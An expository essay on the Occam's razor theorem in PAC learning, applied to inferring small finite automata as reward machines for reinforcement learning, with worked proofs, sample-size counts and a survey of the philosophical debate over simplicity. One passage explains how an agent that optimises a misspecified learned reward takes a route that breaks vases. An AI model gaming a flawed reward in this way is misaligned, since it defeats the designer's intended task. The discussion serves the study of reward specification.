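# The Occam's razor theorem and learning small automata for reinforcement-learning tasks

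## Task automata, labelled traces and probably approximately correct learning

In 1987, Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved the Occam's razor theorem, a result in computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing time learning takes. Roughly, a hypothesis that fits all the data and is much shorter than the data will probably predict well on new data from the same source. Such a guarantee could be useful in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. There the hypothesis can be a small finite automaton that a program infers from records of the agent's behaviour and then uses to reward the agent.

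### Rewards that depend on history

Most reinforcement-learning methods assume that the reward for a step depends only on the current situation and the action (the Markov property). Many tasks break this assumption. For example, *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) points out that an object may be worth collecting only after some prerequisite is met, so the agent needs some record of what it has already done.

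A standard test case is an office floor of 12 by 9 cells, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for visiting a coffee machine and then the office. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) work through one run in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The agent starts one cell to the right of the coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back, then walks two cells down into the office and gets the reward. If it had skipped the coffee and walked straight down, it would have made the same last move into the same cell but received 0, so the reward can't be a function of position alone.

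The remedy is to summarise the history in a small machine that runs alongside the agent. The machine reads symbols, so a labelling function, such as a sensor or a piece of the simulator's code, turns each step into a symbol that describes what happened. The *event alphabet* is the finite set of these k symbols, and a *trace* is a sequence of them. An *episode* is one run of the agent, recorded as a trace with its label or its sequence of rewards.

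A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) has n states, including one start state and a set of accepting states. Its transition table gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol. The DFA reads a trace one symbol at a time, accepting it if the last state is accepting and rejecting it otherwise. Its only memory is its current state, so if two traces lead to the same state, extending both with the same symbols gives the same result.

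A *reward machine* is a finite automaton that outputs a reward on each transition instead of a single accept or reject at the end. (This is the "simple" version in Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), *Reward Machines*; their general version outputs a reward function at each state.) The agent chooses its action from its position and the machine's current state. With 108 cells and four machine states, there are 432 combinations, over which the reward is Markovian again, so ordinary algorithms apply. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that these machines cannot express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached some state, with no upper bound on the count, because a finite machine has only finitely many states to count with.

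### The coffee-and-vase task

The office world of Toro Icarte and colleagues also contains decorations that break when the agent steps on them, and their example machine pays 1 only for a delivery with nothing broken. A stripped-down version needs three symbols: c (pick up coffee), o (reach the office) and d (break a vase). Steps on which none of these happens leave no symbol in the trace. The intended task, meaning what the designer wants rewarded, accepts a trace if some o comes after some c and no d occurs anywhere. Four states are enough:

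| State | Situation | on c | on o | on d | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | no coffee yet | q1 | q0 | q3 | no |
| q1 | carrying coffee | q1 | q2 | q3 | no |
| q2 | delivered | q2 | q2 | q3 | yes |
| q3 | vase broken | q3 | q3 | q3 | no |

Four states are also necessary. State q2 differs from the others because it is accepting. Reading o leads to acceptance from q1 but not from q0, and no continuation leads to acceptance from q3. Merging any two states would therefore change the label of some trace.

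Now take a rival with three states, in which breakages have no effect:

| State | Situation | on c | on o | on d | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r0 (start) | no coffee yet | r1 | r0 | r0 | no |
| r1 | carrying coffee | r1 | r2 | r1 | no |
| r2 | delivered | r2 | r2 | r2 | yes |

Reading d never changes the rival automaton's state, so the rival accepts a trace exactly when some o comes after some c. The four-state automaton for the intended task also requires that no d occurs. The two therefore disagree exactly on deliveries that also contain a breakage, whether the vase breaks before, during or after the trip. Of the 27 possible traces of length three, these are dco, cdo and cod, which the rival accepts and the four-state automaton rejects.

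Turning either DFA into a reward machine takes a little care. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) describes a common method, which gives a reward of 1 on any transition that enters an accepting state from a different state, and 0 otherwise. On the trace cod, the four-state automaton would then give a reward of 1 at the delivery and no penalty when the vase breaks, although the DFA rejects the whole trace. The machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues avoids the problem by ending the episode at the delivery. If the episode continues, a reward of −1 on the transition from q2 to q3 fixes the problem by making the undiscounted total 1 for accepted traces and 0 for rejected ones.

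### Samples, consistency and the prefix tree

A designer can write the automaton by hand, though Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, call this labour-intensive and prone to specification errors. Parac, Ardon and colleagues have a language model write it from a description of the task. The remaining option is to infer it from episodes.

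A *sample* is a set of m recorded episodes, and an automaton is *consistent* with the sample if it gives the recorded label, or the recorded rewards, on every episode. Suppose a sample has six episodes, with co and oco labelled "accept" and c, o, oo and dc labelled "reject". The four-state automaton is consistent with this sample. The rival is too, because the only episode with a breakage, dc, contains no delivery.

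No two-state automaton is consistent with this sample. One state would have to accept and the other reject. If the start state rejects, then c must lead back to it, so co and o end in the same state even though their labels differ. If the start state accepts, then c and o both lead to the other state, so co and oo end in the same state, again with different labels. The smallest consistent automaton therefore has three states. The usual symbol for this number is *opt*, and computing it is hard in general. Here, opt is smaller than the size of the intended task.

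The smallest consistent automaton is also not unique. No episode in the sample has a d while the agent carries coffee, so that entry of the rival's table could be r0, r1 or r2 and still fit the data. A seventh episode, cdo with the label "reject", would eliminate the rival as written, but not the variant in which d leads from r1 back to r0, as if the agent had spilt the coffee and had to fetch another. That variant still has three states, and it wrongly accepts cdco.

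At the other extreme is an automaton that memorises the sample. *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (Guha, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard construction, the *prefix tree acceptor*. It has one state for each prefix of an accepted trace, each symbol leads from a prefix to the prefix one symbol longer, and the accepting states are those of the complete accepted traces. For the six episodes above, the prefixes are the empty trace, c, o, co, oc and oco, which gives six states, plus a dead state for any trace that isn't one of these prefixes. The resulting DFA accepts only co and oco, so it rejects cco, a valid delivery in which the agent visited the coffee machine twice.

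The prefix tree also shows that consistency with the sample does not determine how an automaton labels unseen traces. Adding any trace outside the sample to the accepted list and rebuilding the tree gives a new automaton that is still consistent with the original six episodes. For any finite set of unseen traces, and any choice of labels for them, some consistent automaton gives exactly those labels. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, make the same point about storing a sample in a table, which is always consistent but which nobody would expect to predict anything. Unlike the three- and four-state automata, the prefix tree keeps growing as accepted episodes come in, by up to one state per symbol. The 1987 theorem concerns hypotheses that stay much smaller than the data.

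Recorded rewards give more information than a single label. If the machine gives rewards as described above, the running total after each step gives the label of the trace up to that step, so the episode cdo with rewards 0, 0, 0 shows that none of c, cd and cdo is accepted. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, set out this correspondence between machines that give an output at every step and samples that label every prefix. However, m still counts episodes rather than prefixes, because the prefixes of a trace come from a single run and depend on one another.

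### Error and PAC learning

Since consistency cannot say which automaton will do well on the next episode, the theory needs a measure of doing well. Suppose that episodes come independently from some fixed probability distribution D, and that a *target automaton* produces the labels. The *error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it and the target disagree on a fresh episode from D:

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D,

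where h is the hypothesis, f the target and x a trace.

An automaton's error depends on the distribution of traces as well as on the automaton itself. Suppose the four-state automaton is the target, and the agent delivers coffee in half of its episodes and breaks a vase in one delivery out of fifty. The rival's error is then 1/2 × 1/50, or 1%. With the same transition tables, its error would be 3/27, or about 11%, if all 27 traces of length three were equally likely.

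*Probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning requires low error with high probability. The learner receives a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, both between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a hypothesis with error at most ε, whatever the distribution D and whichever target in the given class produced the labels. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025), the definition needs ε because some cases are so rare that no reasonable sample will contain them, and δ because the sample may be very unrepresentative (fifty episodes in a row without a delivery, for instance).

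Leslie Valiant introduced the model in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), in a form slightly different from the modern one. He used a single parameter h, with 1/h bounding both the error and the chance of failure. The random examples his learner saw were all positive, but it could also query an oracle. Its hypothesis could never accept something that the target rejects, so the rival would fail however rare broken vases were. The modern definition counts both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections towards the error, and the rival passes under it at ε = 0.05.

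Valiant also required the learner to run in polynomial time. For automata, *Learning DFA from Simple Examples* (Parekh and Honavar, 2001) requires the running time to be polynomial in the number of states of the target, the maximum length of a trace, the size of the alphabet, 1/ε and 1/δ. The bound includes the maximum length because a DFA accepts or rejects traces of any length, and a single very long trace could otherwise take more time to process than the bound allows.

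The PAC guarantee holds whatever the distribution D, and the learner need not know D, but the test episodes must come from the same D as the training episodes. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest, where the guarantee no longer applies.

### Prediction, recovery and behaviour

One goal for an inferred automaton is low error, as PAC learning defines it. We call this goal prediction, meaning that the automaton correctly labels nearly all episodes drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

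Recovery is stricter because it requires the automaton to agree with the target on every possible trace, including those that D almost never produces. Parekh and Honavar define a similar criterion separately, "probably exactly learnable", which drops ε and keeps only δ, the chance of failure. But their formula requires only that the probability of disagreement under D be zero. If the sampled episodes come from a part of the building without vases, the rival satisfies the formula even though it is a different automaton from the target. Even exact recovery yields only the target, which may not be the intended task. If the person labelling the episodes checks whether coffee arrived but never looks at the floor, the rival is the target, and a perfect learner will return it.

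The designer usually wants an agent trained on the learned reward to do the intended task. The assumption of a single distribution is harder to justify here, because training changes the agent, and the agent produces the episodes. The rival's 1% error was measured on episodes from a *behaviour policy* (the policy that the agent followed while the sample was collected) that mostly walks around the vases. Suppose an agent now optimises the rival's reward, with a discount that makes quick deliveries worth more, in a building where the shortest route goes through a vase. The agent learns to take that route, so every episode is a delivery with a breakage, and the rival's error rises from 1% to 100% without any change to its table. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same drift in language models, where developers fit a reward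 model to the outputs of an early policy and then apply it to a policy that moves steadily away from that one.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified form of policy-gradient training, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement, and prove that some errors in a reward are harmless and a few even speed up learning. Which errors do harm depends on the initial policy and the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Shehab and colleagues note that several reward machines can make the same policy optimal, so recovering the true one isn't strictly necessary for good behaviour. If the vases are in a corner that no sensible route crosses, an agent trained on the rival will deliver coffee exactly as the designer hoped.

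## The Occam theorem, its proof, and what it says about simplicity

A three-state automaton, a four-state automaton and a seven-state prefix tree fit the six coffee episodes equally well. Among consistent hypotheses, the 1987 theorem gives stronger guarantees for those with shorter descriptions. The proof takes a few lines and depends on simplicity less than the theorem's name suggests.

### What the 1987 paper showed

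*Occam's Razor*, by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, is named after the principle, associated with the medieval theologian William of Occam, that simpler explanations are preferable. It shows that if a polynomial-time method can find a nearly minimum consistent hypothesis for any sequence of observations, then it yields a polynomial-time learner in Valiant's sense. A nearly minimum hypothesis is enough, which helps because finding the smallest one is computationally hard for several classes, including DFAs. The hypothesis may even grow with the number of observations, m, as long as it grows more slowly than m.

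Two years later Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, described the result as a relationship between data compression and learning. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the traces of 1,000 episodes, but only Alice has the labels. She can send Bob 1,000 bits, one for each label, or send him an automaton consistent with the labels to run on the traces. If the automaton takes 32 bits, she saves 968 bits. A poor predictor is very unlikely to achieve such a saving by luck, and the proof makes this precise.

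### The proof for a finite class

Let H be a finite set of automata, fixed before data collection, and let |H| be its size. A target automaton f labels m episodes drawn independently from D. An automaton in H is *bad* if its error exceeds ε. The learner returns an automaton in H that is consistent with the sample, and fails if that automaton is bad. The argument below follows Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, with the constants filled in.

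Start with a single bad automaton h. On one fresh episode, h agrees with f with probability less than 1 − ε. The episodes are independent, so these probabilities multiply, and h agrees with f on all m episodes with probability at most

(1 − ε)^m.

The three-state rival from the coffee task had an error of 1% when the agent mostly walked around the vases. It therefore fits all of 100 episodes with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and all of 500 episodes with probability about 0.7%.

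That would be enough if the learner had picked its automaton before seeing the data. But it picks afterwards, and it picks a survivor. If H contained 1,000 automata with the rival's error, six or seven of them would survive 500 episodes on average, and the learner might return any of these. So the proof has to bound the chance that any bad automaton survives. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*). H contains at most |H| bad automata, so

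Pr[some bad h in H is consistent with the sample] ≤ |H| (1 − ε)^m.

Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), the right-hand side is at most |H| e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ (1/ε) (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With this many episodes, the probability is at least 1 − δ that no bad automaton in H is consistent with the sample. In that case, any consistent automaton the learner returns has error at most ε, whether it is the smallest, the largest or the first one the learner finds.

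For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, a class of 1,000 automata needs 991 episodes and a class of a million needs 1,682. Making the class a thousand times larger adds only about 690 episodes, because the bound depends on the logarithm of |H|. Without the logarithm, the theorem would be useless for automata, because their number grows very quickly with the number of states.

### Where the assumptions enter

We can multiply the probabilities because the episodes are independent. If the sample were one episode copied 500 times, the rival would survive with probability 99% instead of 0.7%. The multiplication also requires every episode to come from D, the same distribution that defines the error. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independent sampling the only unverifiable assumption in his version of the theory. His example is predicting rain, where days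 are not perfectly independent but well-separated days come reasonably close. Episodes from an agent that is still learning raise a similar problem, since its behaviour in one episode can depend on what happened in the one before.

The class H must also be fixed before the data are seen, and it must include every automaton that the procedure could have returned on any sample. Otherwise one could build the prefix tree for the sample at hand, set H to contain only that automaton, and conclude from |H| = 1 that 300 episodes guarantee an error of 1%. This reasoning fails because (1 − ε)^m is the survival probability of one automaton fixed in advance, whereas the prefix tree changes with the sample and is consistent with it by construction. A designer can make the same mistake by accident. Suppose they try all automata with up to three states, find that none fits, add a symbol to the event alphabet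 and try again. Even if the last class searched is small, H must also include the classes from the failed attempts and any others that the designer would have gone on to try.

Correct labels are necessary for two reasons. First, the learner can only compare an automaton with the recorded labels, so agreement with those labels has to mean agreement with the target. Second, the learner needs at least one consistent automaton to return, and the target is one if it is in H and the labels are correct. If a faulty sensor flips one label in a hundred at random, the target agrees with all the labels from 500 episodes only 0.7% of the time, and the learner may well find no consistent automaton in H.

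Langford's more general bound covers this case, because it doesn't require consistency. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H predicts recorded labels with an error of at most

(error rate on the sample) + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The square root makes this bound much weaker. With 1,000 automata, 991 episodes and δ = 5%, the margin is about 7 percentage points, compared with 1 point in the consistent case.

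The probability 1 − δ describes the draw of the sample, not the automaton the learner returns. Suppose that δ = 0.05 and H contains only bad automata. In at least 95% of samples the learner will find nothing consistent, and in the rest it will return a bad automaton. The theorem holds, but anyone who finds a consistent automaton and concludes that it is 95% likely to be good will be wrong every time. Sterkenburg (2024) explains in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that such guarantees concern what to expect before sampling and, strictly speaking, imply nothing about the selected hypothesis except that a reliable method selected it.

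### Counting bits instead of hypotheses

The finite-class version requires the designer to choose a maximum size in advance and gives every automaton in the class the same bound. A version based on description length avoids both limitations.

Suppose that a code, fixed in advance, writes each automaton as a string of bits, and that no string is the beginning of another. Give an automaton whose description has b bits the weight 2^(−b). This weight is the probability that a sequence of fair coin tosses, read as bits, begins with that description. The tosses can begin with at most one description, because no description is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1.

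The proof uses these weights to share out the failure probability δ, so an automaton with b bits gets the share δ · 2^(−b). As before, an automaton with error above ε survives m episodes with probability at most e^(−εm). Setting this equal to the automaton's share and solving for ε gives

ε = (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If an automaton with a description of length b has error above (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m, its chance of being consistent with the sample is at most δ · 2^(−b). Summed over all automata, these chances total at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, *every* consistent automaton has error at most (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m, where b is the length of its own description.

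Langford proves this for any weights that sum to at most 1. He calls the weights a "prior", with quotation marks because they need not express anyone's beliefs. Setting every weight to 1/|H| recovers the finite-class bound.

For a numerical case, here is a plain code for automata over the three symbols c, o and d. It writes the number of states n as n − 1 ones followed by a zero, and then uses one bit per state to mark the accepting states. The transition table comes last, with just enough bits per entry to name a state. (The start state is always the first.) The four-state coffee automaton takes 4 + 4 + 12 × 2 = 32 bits, and the three-state rival takes 3 + 3 + 9 × 2 = 24. If the four-state automaton is consistent with 1,000 episodes and δ is 5%, the bound on its error is

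(32 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 1,000 ≈ 2.5%.

Getting the bound down to 1% would take 2,518 episodes.

The formula also shows why the 1987 theorem could allow hypotheses that grow with the sample. If b grows like the square root of m, b/m and the bound both shrink towards zero. But the bound never becomes small if b grows in proportion to m, as it does for a prefix tree when new accepted traces keep arriving. Even one bit per episode gives a bound of at least ln 2, or 69%, which is higher than the 50% error rate expected from guessing labels by coin toss.

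Checking a finished automaton on episodes the learner never saw takes fewer episodes. If it labels 300 of them correctly, its error is at most 1% with the same confidence, however large the automaton is. No union bound is needed because the automaton was fixed before these episodes were drawn. Langford recommends this test-set method for reporting results. Its drawback is that the learner can't train on the held-out episodes, and Langford notes that for some problems the extra examples reduce the error from 50% to zero. He also compared the two methods on real data sets, holding out a fifth of the data for the test-set bound and training on all of it for the Occam bound. The Occam bound was sometimes better on the smaller data sets.

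No proof can tighten the bound much using the same information. For any choice of weights, m and δ, Langford constructs a learning problem in which the bound fails with probability at least δ − δ², which is 4.75% when δ is 5%. In this problem, a coin toss decides each label, and each classifier reads its own noisy copy of the label. The copies err independently, so with many classifiers, a bad one is more likely to have a low training error by chance. A much tighter bound requires extra information about the classifiers. For example, if they all computed the same function, the test-set bound would apply to the whole set.

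### The version with Kolmogorov complexity

Automata have some of this redundancy. Swapping the names of two states other than the start state changes the transition table but not which traces the automaton accepts, so the code uses extra bits to distinguish equivalent automata. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* (Li, Tromp and Vitányi, 2003) aims to remove such effects of format from the theorem by replacing description length with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object on a fixed universal computer.

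More precisely, they use the length of the shortest program that outputs the learner's hypothesis when given the *target* as input, along with limits on the target's size and on the length of the examples. This measure can use the target even though the learner doesn't know it, because the union bound only has to cover the hypotheses that the learner might return for this particular target, which was fixed before the sample. Fewer than 2^b programs are shorter than b bits, so fewer than 2^b hypotheses have complexity below b, and the proof works as before.

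Suppose that the complexity of the output stays below m/g(m), where g increases with m and measures how much the learner compresses the data. Li and colleagues show that a sample is large enough if it meets two conditions:

m ≥ (2/ε) ln(2/δ) and g(m) ≥ (2 ln 2)/ε.

The 2/δ appears because their learner may use randomness, and half of δ covers the chance that it fails to find a suitable hypothesis.

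A learner that wrote out every transition table three times would triple b in the length-based bound but barely change the Kolmogorov complexity. Li and colleagues also give a less artificial example, learning a conjunction such as "x1 and not x3". The standard algorithm starts with every possible condition and deletes those that a positive example contradicts. David Haussler's greedy algorithm goes on to look for a short conjunction. By their analysis, the standard algorithm often needs fewer examples, although Haussler's is better when the target is short. So searching harder for a short hypothesis doesn't always reduce the number of examples needed.

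No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a designer can't directly calculate this bound for a given automaton. Li and colleagues describe the length-based theorem as a computable approximation to theirs.

### The objection that only the count matters

Based on the theorem, the 1987 paper claimed, in a sentence that Sterkenburg quotes, that anyone who follows Occam's razor will, under broad conditions, very probably arrive at hypotheses that predict new data well. Kearns and Vazirani likewise describe the result as a formal justification of the Occam principle, "albeit in a restricted setting".

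The proof uses the hypothesis set H only through its size, |H|, so it doesn't matter what the hypotheses look like. Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, in a paper that the 1987 paper built on. He derived similar guarantees for sets of simple hypotheses, then remarked that any other set of the same size would have given identical results.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a deliberately absurd example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He lists all classification rules in a standard order, for example by program length and then alphabetically. For a sample of m episodes, he keeps only the rules whose positions in the list are p^(p^p), where p is a prime number no larger than m. The first two are rules number 16 and 7,625,597,484,987. The position of the third has 2,185 digits, so almost all of these programs are extremely long. But there are only 168 prime numbers up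 to 1,000, so if one of these rules fits 1,000 episodes, the bound on its error is (ln 168 + ln 20)/1,000, or 0.8%, compared with 2.5% for the four-state coffee automaton. Shalizi concludes that simple rules get good bounds because they are scarce, and that any other scarce kind of rule would do as well.

Any list of 2^b hypotheses can be numbered, which gives each hypothesis a description of b bits in a code made for that list. "Simple" then means only "on the list". Shalizi's rules can be called simple in this sense, because "rule number p^(p^p), with p = 5" is a short description. Sterkenburg makes the same point in terms of languages: for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, there is another language in which it is complex. A designer could even write the four-state automaton as a single bit, which would give it a weight of 1/2. But the weights sum to at most 1, so all the other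 automata would have to share the remaining half.

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann formalised the objection in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) by proving a theorem very similar to the 1987 one. On the usual interpretation, his theorem would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor", a preference for more complex hypotheses. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis explain in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025), an Occam algorithm in effect searches the C simplest hypotheses, for some number C. Herrmann's algorithm searches the C most complex ones instead and needs the same sample size.

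A learner that searches only complex hypotheses might find none that fits. Herrmann argues in a 2018 conference abstract that Occam algorithms face the same difficulty. On his account, learning is possible when the set of hypotheses grows slowly enough and the learner is sure to output one that is approximately correct. This requires the hypotheses to have a "similarity property", which Keinath-Esmail and Louis explain as meaning that some hypotheses are close enough to the target to fit the sample. Herrmann thinks learning succeeds mainly because of this unstated assumption.

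### The reply from realizability

Keinath-Esmail and Louis, two physicists at Oxford, disagree with Herrmann about this last point. They start from the same premise, that a learner's list must contain a consistent hypothesis for it to return. The usual way to ensure this is to assume that the target itself is on the list, an assumption learning theorists call *realizability*.

Their next premise is that an Occam algorithm automatically satisfies this assumption. Its limit on output size is never below the size of the target, and its candidates include everything within that limit. The target is therefore always a candidate, so there is no need for a similarity property.

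A list of complicated hypotheses has no such guarantee. It will contain the target only by luck, or if its author already knew something about the target. Keinath-Esmail and Louis give an example as odd as Shalizi's, in which someone knows that the target's position in a list of all hypotheses follows a formula involving Ramanujan primes and the Riemann zeta function. An algorithm that searched only those positions would be a good PAC learner, but nobody would have a reason to search there without that knowledge.

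Finally, they argue that length is a convenient way to organise a search when little is known about the target. Length can't be negative, and only finitely many descriptions are shorter than any given limit. A learner can therefore start with the shortest and keep raising the limit until it includes the target. It can't start with the most complex hypothesis, because there may not be one. There is no most complex DFA, for example, since adding an unreachable state to any automaton gives a larger one that accepts the same traces. For this reason Keinath-Esmail and Louis call Herrmann's algorithm ill-posed.

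In a July 2025 update to his note, Shalizi sympathises with much of this reply but thinks the last charge is unfair. The Anti-Occam algorithms seem to him well-defined but dependent on the choice of representation, as do the original Occam algorithms. Keinath-Esmail and Louis themselves say that the weaknesses of the Anti-Occam algorithm do not defeat Herrmann's general argument.

The coffee task shows what is right about their reply. Suppose a designer fixes a list of 1,000 randomly generated automata with a hundred states each. If one of them fitted 1,000 episodes, the bound on its error would be 1%, better than the 2.5% for the four-state automaton. But almost certainly none of them would fit, so the designer would have no automaton to apply the bound to. If the designer instead searched from the shortest description upwards, they would find a consistent automaton by the time the limit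 reached 32 bits.

However, a learner can search any list from the beginning, even one in a very strange order. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that other measures with a lower limit would work in principle. The result depends on how early the target appears in the list. Ordering by number of states is a good choice if the target has few states, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it does. The "no free lunch" theorems also show that, averaged over all possible targets, a learner that prefers simplicity does no better than random guessing. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this too, and they think the important question for AI is why the data people care about is so simple.

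Herrmann also complained that the theorem proves only that Occam algorithms learn, when it would be more striking if everything learnable had an Occam algorithm. A partial converse has existed since 1990, and Keinath-Esmail (2023) strengthened it in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*. But Keinath-Esmail and Louis don't think that the converse justifies Occam's razor either, since the existence of an Occam algorithm for a class doesn't make it better than other learners for that class. They also doubt that the 1987 authors meant their philosophical remarks seriously, and call them "decorative prose". As evidence, they point out that Warmuth later co-wrote a paper that described Occam algorithms as using a "small" hypothesis class and didn't mention simplicity.

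### Sterkenburg's means-ends argument

Sterkenburg accepts the objection for single hypotheses but argues that the theory does support a preference for simplicity in the *class* of hypotheses that a learner considers.

He measures a class's simplicity by its *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, the largest number of traces that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose a class contains only the four-state coffee automaton and the three-state rival. They disagree about the trace cdo, so the class can label it either way. Labelling two traces in all four possible ways would take at least four automata, so the VC dimension is 1. The class of all DFAs has infinite VC dimension, because a prefix tree can give any labels to any finite set of traces. Blumer and colleagues note that a finite class H has VC dimension at most log₂|H|. A class with few members is therefore simple in this sense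 even if each member is complicated, and the VC dimension doesn't depend on how the hypotheses are written down.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The problem is to predict labels from independent examples, and the aim is low error.
2. The learner starts with some prior knowledge about the problem and expresses it as a class of hypotheses.
3. A method is good relative to that knowledge if, whatever the distribution, it probably finds a hypothesis with an error close to the lowest in the class.
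4. A method with this guarantee exists only if the class has finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee for the same number of examples.
5. So a learner who wants the guarantee should express its prior knowledge in as simple a class as that knowledge allows.

Premise 4 is a theorem, but the others are open to dispute. For example, the philosopher Kevin Kelly rejects the framework in premise 1. He thinks Occam's razor should help us find true theories, and that passive prediction is the wrong goal. He also points out that people act on their beliefs, and their actions can change the distribution the data came from. An agent that optimises a learned reward can change the distribution in the same way.

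Premise 3 is weaker than it may sound, because the best hypothesis in the class may still be bad. If a designer allows only three states and the target needs four, the theorem guarantees only that the learner will probably find nearly the best three-state automaton. That automaton has an error of at most 1% if the agent rarely breaks a vase, but the error could be much higher with a clumsier agent, and collecting more episodes wouldn't reduce it. Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that the theory gives no guidance on which class to choose. Sterkenburg agrees and claims only a justification relative to the learner's prior knowledge.

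The conclusion therefore needs its last words, "as that knowledge allows". Without them, the argument would recommend a class with a single hypothesis, which has VC dimension 0 and leaves nothing to learn. Prior knowledge is usually a reason to choose a larger class, so that it contains a good hypothesis.

In 2025 Sterkenburg published a draft sequel under the same main title, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, about learners that don't have to settle on one class in advance. For automata, the classes could be all automata with at most one state, all those with at most two, and so on, each class with a weight fixed before the learner sees the data. The learner then minimises the error on the sample plus a penalty, which is larger for classes with a higher VC dimension or a lower weight. It may accept a few errors on the sample to get a much smaller automaton.

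Sterkenburg discusses the worry that this is circular. The guarantees are strongest when the good hypotheses are in the classes that the learner favours, so the preference for simplicity might just be an assumption that the world is simple. He answers that anyone who wants the guarantees has to trade some fit for simplicity, whether or not the truth is simple. This seems a good reason to have *some* ordering of classes, but it less clearly supports any particular ordering, and Sterkenburg grants that the theory can't determine which one to use.

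### What the two sides grant

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Shalizi calls the theorem "perfectly valid" and objects only to the argument people build on it. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms give no epistemic justification for Occam's razor, meaning no reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They consider the preference for short hypotheses a practical way to organise a search. Sterkenburg calls his justification epistemic because its goal is low error, but he doesn't assume or conclude that the best hypothesis is simple. The remaining disagreement is partly about what Occam's razor is. For Shalizi it concerns truth, which is different from predictive accuracy, because a model we know to be wrong may predict better than the correct one if the correct one is too hard to fit.

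The theorem bounds the error of a hypothesis that fits the data, and neither side takes it to show that the truth is simple. In the coffee task, the simplest consistent automaton may well be the wrong one. After 100 episodes, the simpler rival is still consistent with the data 37% of the time. In those cases, the bound on its error is 20%, while the bound for the correct four-state automaton is 25%. Both bounds hold, since the actual errors are 1% and 0. The rival's bound is lower because its description is eight bits shorter.

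## How many episodes a small automaton needs

To calculate a sample size from the theorem, a designer needs |H|, the number of automata the learner might return. If the number of states is limited, counting these automata takes only a few lines.

### Counting transition tables

The transition table of a DFA with n states over k events has kn entries, and each entry names one of the n states. That makes n^(kn) possible tables. Each state is either accepting or not, which multiplies the number by 2^n. The start state can always be the first one, because the names of the states are arbitrary. So the number of DFAs with n states is at most

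n^(kn) · 2^n.

In the coffee task, n = 4 and k = 3, so this is 4^12 × 2^4 = 2^28, or about 268 million. Naming one of them takes 28 bits. The earlier code used 32 because it also wrote down the number of states, which is unnecessary if the designer fixes n in advance. With ε = δ = 5%, the theorem requires

(28 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 0.05 ≈ 448.1,

so 449 episodes are enough. An error of at most 1% takes 2,241. Extra confidence is cheap by comparison: reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the 449 only to 527.

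The count also covers every smaller DFA, since adding unreachable states doesn't change which traces a DFA accepts. If the target has four states, a learner that returns a smallest consistent automaton will return one with at most four, so the 2^28 count includes it. The learner doesn't need n as an input, but the designer needs an upper limit on the target's size to calculate m.

Because of this padding, and because the states' names are arbitrary, the 2^28 automata include many duplicates. *On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata* (Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit) counts the distinct languages, where a language is the set of traces that an automaton accepts. The last two columns below give the sample size calculated from each count for ε = δ = 5%.

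| States n | Events k | Automata, n^(kn) · 2^n | Distinct languages | Episodes (automata) | Episodes (languages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 157,464 | 42,042 | 300 | 273 |
| 4 | 3 | 268,435,456 | 26,659,656 | 449 | 402 |
| 6 | 2 | 139,314,069,504 | 290,480,170 | 574 | 450 |

The last row counts each language 480 times on average, but this adds only 124 episodes because the bound depends on the logarithm of the count. The smaller figures are valid for the same learner, since if two automata have the same language, either both fit the sample or neither does.

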